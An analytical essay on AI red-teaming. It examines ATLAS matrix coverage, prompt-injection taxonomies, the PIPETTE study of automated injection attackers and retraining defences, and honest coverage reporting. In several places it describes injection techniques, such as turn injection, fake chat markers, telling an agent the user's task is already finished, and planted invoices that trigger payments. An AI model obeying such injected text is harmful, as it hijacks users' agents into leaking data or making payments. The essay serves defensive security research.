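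Sinha and colleagues support this by citing an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting a conventional software fault. The separation is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, since a paper about AI red teaming will almost by definition attack an AI component. The review also covers what researchers publish rather than what companies do, and Microsoft's team has done both kinds of work for years.

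Opponents reply that AI systems are fundamentally different. They want separate centres for reporting AI faults and separate reward schemes for finding them, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. One real difference is that many weaknesses in models cannot be fully repaired, while a programmer can often fix an ordinary software fault with a small code change.

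Sinha and colleagues accept this difference but point out that cybersecurity has permanent problems too. Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors, has no general fix, so the industry blocks particular attacks and adds other layers of protection. They recommend treating a weakness such as prompt injection as a class of faults and each working attack as a separate fault. Microsoft similarly doesn't consider a prompt injection a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an unintended action. EchoLeak received its own number and fix, although prompt injection in general remains unsolved.

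Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want red teaming to have a wider scope and challenge the assumptions behind a whole project. It would cover seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and involve lawyers, managers, ethicists and specialists in the system's field as well as engineers. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI.

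The two positions overlap. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity, and Sinha and colleagues advise cyber teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when an exercise covers harm to people's mental health. They disagree more about how much the term "red-teaming" should cover. The practical risk of a broad definition is that a company can say it has red-teamed a product without saying what it tested. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) found that the term had no settled meaning and warned that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". Feffer and Sinha both later helped write the paper that argues for the cybersecurity definition.

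The cybersecurity definition of red teaming fits an exercise built from ATLAS well, because every scenario has an attacker, a starting point and a condition for success. It fits less well when a harm has no attacker, as with a biased image generator. At the insurer, a cyber red team could show that a fraudster can get a false payment into the queue. It would be less likely to ask whether an assistant that reads strangers' email should propose payments at all, a question best asked before anyone builds the assistant.

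## How much does covering the matrix tell you about security?

Suppose the insurer's team tries every ATLAS technique that applies to the claims assistant and colours a cell green when the attack fails. After some repairs, the whole matrix is green. This doesn't prove that the assistant is secure, though a manager could easily think it does.

Companies already sell charts of this kind. Immersive Labs' *Visualize your AI threat defense coverage against MITRE ATLAS* advertises "an instant picture of your defensive capabilities" from a heat map that colours all 16 tactics by the training labs a team has completed. Completed labs show what staff have practised, but they don't test whether a fraudster's email can get money out of the insurer. The insurer's green cells are better evidence because they come from attacks on the assistant itself, but a cell can turn green after a single attempt with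 one prompt.

### What a green cell leaves open

ATLAS divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques, according to how the prompt arrives and what triggers it, but attackers can construct the prompt in far more ways. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a separate taxonomy, PIATLAS, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques based on how the attacker constructs the text.

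An attacker needs only one class that works, so a system is as strong as its resistance to the worst one. If R_c is the share of scenarios in which the system holds out against a determined attacker who uses only class c, then

min R_c over the tested classes ≥ min R_c over all classes

A team that leaves out the weakest class will therefore overstate the system's security, however thoroughly it tests the others. Damianakis and Psounis found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker used only turn injection, which fakes part of a conversation's structure. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique. According to the PIATLAS research, the usual benchmarks for agents' defences contain only two to four of the six classes.

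An attacker can also have a high success rate but find few distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests of ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, which succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities when it only refined attacks that already worked. It found 81 when it only explored, although its success rate was lower, at 40.0%.

People who defend ordinary computer networks have the same difficulty with ATT&CK. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Antonia Feffer (2026) asks whether a detection rule tagged with a technique detects every meaningful way of performing it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026) proposes counting the distinct ways of performing a technique that a rule can observe, which the centre calls implementation coverage. The centre's case study of 144 rules for Windows logs, *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, concludes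 that technique labels alone don't show how deep or good the detection is. A red team could similarly count the distinct ways it has tried to perform each technique.

Separate tests also leave combinations untried. The insurer's team might find that the payment tool stays blocked just after outside text arrives, and that the access check refuses a file requested by a delayed instruction. The team would then mark both cells green, even though a delayed instruction to request a payment might still get past the block.

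A team can't test every combination of techniques, since just twenty can form 116,280 different chains of four. Most of those chains would make no sense, but the team still has to choose which to test. Records of past attacks give limited guidance. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) compared 51 campaigns recorded in ATT&CK and found that they shared small fragments but no common overall structure. It also found that none of the 691 ATT&CK techniques it checked had an entry for system requirements, so a team would have to work out for itself what each step needs from the one before.

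The catalogue also lags behind attackers. Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot through its document search in August 2024, but MITRE added its entries on poisoned retrieval only in March 2025. On 27 October 2025, MITRE created the ATLAS tactic for Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to another. It added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK a year later, in the same release as its record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

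A team's coverage percentage falls as techniques are added to the catalogue. A team that had tested everything in the September 2025 data would have covered at most 65% of the July 2026 techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* already lists 84 techniques in November 2025, which would have reduced the team's coverage to 79% within about two months.

### Why a shared list is still useful

A team without a list will probably test what it already knows. Testers who are good at writing prompts might spend the whole exercise on injections and never ask who supplied the assistant's email tool. Using ATLAS, they would see an empty cell for AI Agent Tool Poisoning and have to test it or explain why they hadn't. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) similarly reports, from the consulting firm's experience, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a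 checkbox exercise.

A list also makes reports easier to compare. If two suppliers both say they tested "data theft", one may mean stolen passwords and the other an image link that leaks data. Technique identifiers show the difference. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and gives the version of each.

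These are good reasons to use the matrix when planning an exercise. But covering the matrix only supports a claim that the team considered every area on the list, which is much weaker than a claim that the system withstood attacks in every area.

The lists themselves have gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share memory, pass on permissions and give each other tasks. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Average scores were lowest for unpredictable behaviour (1.231) and data leakage (1.340), where the researchers expected at least 2. Five of the threats were not covered by any framework.

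Even the 65.3% score may overstate coverage. The researchers used a three-point scale, and 65.3% of 3 is 1.96, so the scale probably ran from 1 to 3. A framework that ignored every threat would then still score 33%. This would also explain how they could report 65.3% overall yet conclude that no framework covers most of any single category.

On the other hand, the researchers' method made low scores likely for frameworks written with single models in mind. They told a language model to search a long technical description of multi-agent systems for threats that differed from the known risks of single models. An expert reviewed the initial list of about 1,700 candidates for plausibility, but nobody has measured how often the final 193 occur.

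Some scenarios are still worth checking at once. In one, a system automatically approves any request that nobody answers within two hours, so an attacker submits one late on a Friday. The insurer can find out in a few minutes whether its payment queue approves unanswered requests this way.

### Where the ATLAS labels come from

A team that can't test everything needs to know which techniques attackers use. ATLAS's maturity labels help somewhat, since each shows what kind of evidence MITRE has for a technique. The table gives the share of techniques with each label in the July 2026 data.

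| Techniques | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 45 (45%) | 51 (50%) | 5 (5%) |
| The 34 with only generative or agentic tags | 7 (21%) | 25 (74%) | 2 (6%) |
| The other 67 | 38 (57%) | 26 (39%) | 3 (4%) |

The difference between the last two rows could arise because attackers seldom use the newer techniques, because of how evidence gets published, or both. A technique becomes Realized only if someone notices a real attack, works out the method and makes it public. Security companies have a commercial reason to publish their own demonstrations, and a demonstration can get the middle label at most.

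MITRE's labels for background research can look odd. It uses Feasible for searching journals and conference papers for information about a target, and Demonstrated for searching preprint repositories. Attackers can obviously read journals, but a victim can't tell that someone read an article, so an incident report is unlikely.

MITRE also has no label for a technique that several capable teams tried without success, and researchers have less reason to publish a failure than a success.

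The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) presents as a way to prioritise emerging or mature threats. Showing only Realized techniques would hide 27 of the 34 that are specific to generative AI and agents.

### Votes and incidents in the OWASP Top 10

OWASP had more incidents to work with when it revised its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for about three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

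Prompt injection stayed in first place, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

That is plausible, but a low count could have other causes. Attackers may find phishing easier. Victims may not realise that an injection caused a leak, or the record may describe the leak without its cause, and a classifier would then probably file it under another risk. Invicti, which sells security testing, goes too far in concluding that low counts mean the defences are working. The better reason to keep prompt injection near the top is direct evidence from tests, in which skilled attackers still succeed against most models.

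Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. A red team that works only from attacker techniques could miss much of this risk, because a model can invent a policy clause without any attacker. Excessive agency, the risk that an application can do more than it needs to, rose from sixth place to third, and its rankings in the vote and the incident data were much closer.

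Prompt injection's low incident count doesn't contradict its Realized label in ATLAS, because a single real attack is enough for that label.

### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Many successful attacks can still come from a narrow test. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains a language model to write indirect prompt injections by rewarding it when an injection works. Developers can then retrain the target on the successful attacks to help it resist them.

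The researchers ran both tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 385 tasks at least once and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 187 and found 4,282, although its default settings gave it twice as many attempts. By the usual measures, PISmith was clearly the better red-teaming tool.

He and colleagues then retrained one copy of the model on each set, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used, with three attacks that neither copy had trained on. One was fixed and imitated chat markers. The other two rewrote their injections after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task. The researchers reported the most successful of the three, which hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 19 of the 40 tasks and the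 copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller set in 11.

The researchers attribute this to the tools mostly rewording a few tricks. Once a trick works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, little pushes the tool to look for others. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) concludes that a vendor who boasts of thousands of successful attacks should say how many were versions of the same attack.

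To test their explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a "dictionary" of up to 32 recurring strategies. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explained a set of attacks that the tools had not been exposed to. If a tool kept finding new strategies, the score should have risen as its collection of injections grew. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

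The score is an imperfect measure of variety. PISmith's score fell even though its collection only grew and so can't have lost strategies. The researchers suggest that repeated attacks crowded rarer ones out of the dictionary. They haven't checked the scoring model against human judgement, and they don't claim that a lack of variety explains the whole difference between 19 and 11.

Other work supports this. Damianakis and Psounis describe a study in which developers added attacks based on just two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-Red converged on a narrow class of strategies when trained against a single defender, and that Google DeepMind rewards its red-teaming model for new techniques rather than new wordings.

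### PIPETTE's remedy

PIPETTE changes both the attack tool and the retraining. The attack tool gets a bonus for each successful injection:

bonus = 1 − (how fully known strategies explain the injection)

A rewording that scores 0.9 gets a bonus of only 0.1, while a new trick that scores 0.2 gets 0.8. An injection that fails gets no bonus, so the tool isn't rewarded for strange text that doesn't work. The software rebuilds its dictionary every 25 training steps, and the bonus for a new trick soon shrinks.

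Retraining teaches the model to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also compares how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey, and rewards tokens that are more likely in the first case. This feedback is more precise than a single score for the whole task. A single score can teach the model to give up whenever a document looks suspicious.

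To test the new attack tool separately, the researchers used its attacks with two ordinary kinds of retraining. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. "Imitation" means the model learned to copy the actions it would have taken without an injection.

| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
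| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE's set was the largest of the three for both models, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so a large set is not a disadvantage in itself. But variety may not be the only reason it worked better, because PIPETTE's tool attacked twelve tasks at each training step and the other two attacked four. It therefore covered more situations as well as searching for more strategies.

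Adding PIPETTE's own retraining cut the success rate of the stronger of the two rewriting attacks on the 40 tasks from 17.5% to 2.5% for Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-4B also completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks after retraining, compared with 60 before. The larger Qwen3.6-27B did slightly worse on users' tasks under the stronger attack, finishing 90% instead of 97.5%.

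These are good results against modest attackers. A model with four billion parameters wrote the injections, and its instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve defences by adapting to each one, which gives reason to expect that a stronger attacker who knows the defence would succeed more often. The practice and test tasks also shared some tools and had similar attack goals.

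### How much 40 tasks can show

He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages apply to known weak spots rather than typical tasks. Limiting the tests to these tasks also reduced the number of runs, since trying both rewriting attacks on all 420 available tasks could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence.

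With 40 tasks, each hijack changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. If the tasks were a random sample of similar weak spots, 19 hijacks would be compatible with a true rate of about 33% to 63%, and 11 hijacks with an overlapping range of about 16% to 43%.

But both copies faced the same tasks, so the comparison depends on how many tasks only one copy failed, which the totals alone don't determine. If all 11 tasks were among the 19, the copies differed on eight tasks, always to the disadvantage of the larger set. Two equally secure copies would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If no task was in both groups, the split would be 19 to 11, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

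The other three comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer add little, because they differ by only one or two tasks. PISmith's set gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but if each setting were a coin toss, it would do worse in at least three of them 31% of the time, so the evidence that its larger set made a worse defence is suggestive at best. The researchers would have needed about 90 separate tasks for each copy to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points.

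PIPETTE's advantage is better supported. Its attacks led to the fewest hijacks in all four settings, 15 in total, against 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. But the four settings use the same 40 tasks, so the results are weaker evidence than 160 separate tests would be.

### What an honest coverage report states

The insurer's matrix needs at least four colours to distinguish techniques that don't apply, techniques the team didn't test, techniques it tested without success, and techniques that worked. The report also has to give the denominator for any percentage. If 40 techniques apply to the assistant and the team tested 30 of them, it can truthfully report 75% coverage of the relevant techniques or 30% coverage of ATLAS.

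A reader should be able to find what the team did for each tested cell. The table gives an invented entry for indirect prompt injection.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | ATLAS, July 2026 data |
| System tested | Copy of the assistant with the live model version, filters and permissions, and a full-sized document store |
| Attacker's access | Can email the claims department and has read the system prompt, but has no account |
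| Variants tried | 30 of the 132 sub-techniques in PIATLAS, from all six classes |
| Attempts | 10 for each variant, 300 in total |
| Result | The model obeyed 9 times; the payment check stopped all 9 requests |
| Chains tried | Planted invoice leading to a payment |
| Left out | 102 sub-techniques, delayed instructions, chains leading to a data leak, attackers who adapt after a failure, and the human supervisor |

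The number of variants matters as much as the number of attempts. With no false payments in 300 attempts, the team can put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate for this mix of attacks. Each variant failed only ten times, so the upper bound for any single variant is 26%. With time for another 300 attempts, the team could use half on the variants that the model obeyed, with testers who know how the payment check works, and half on new variants.
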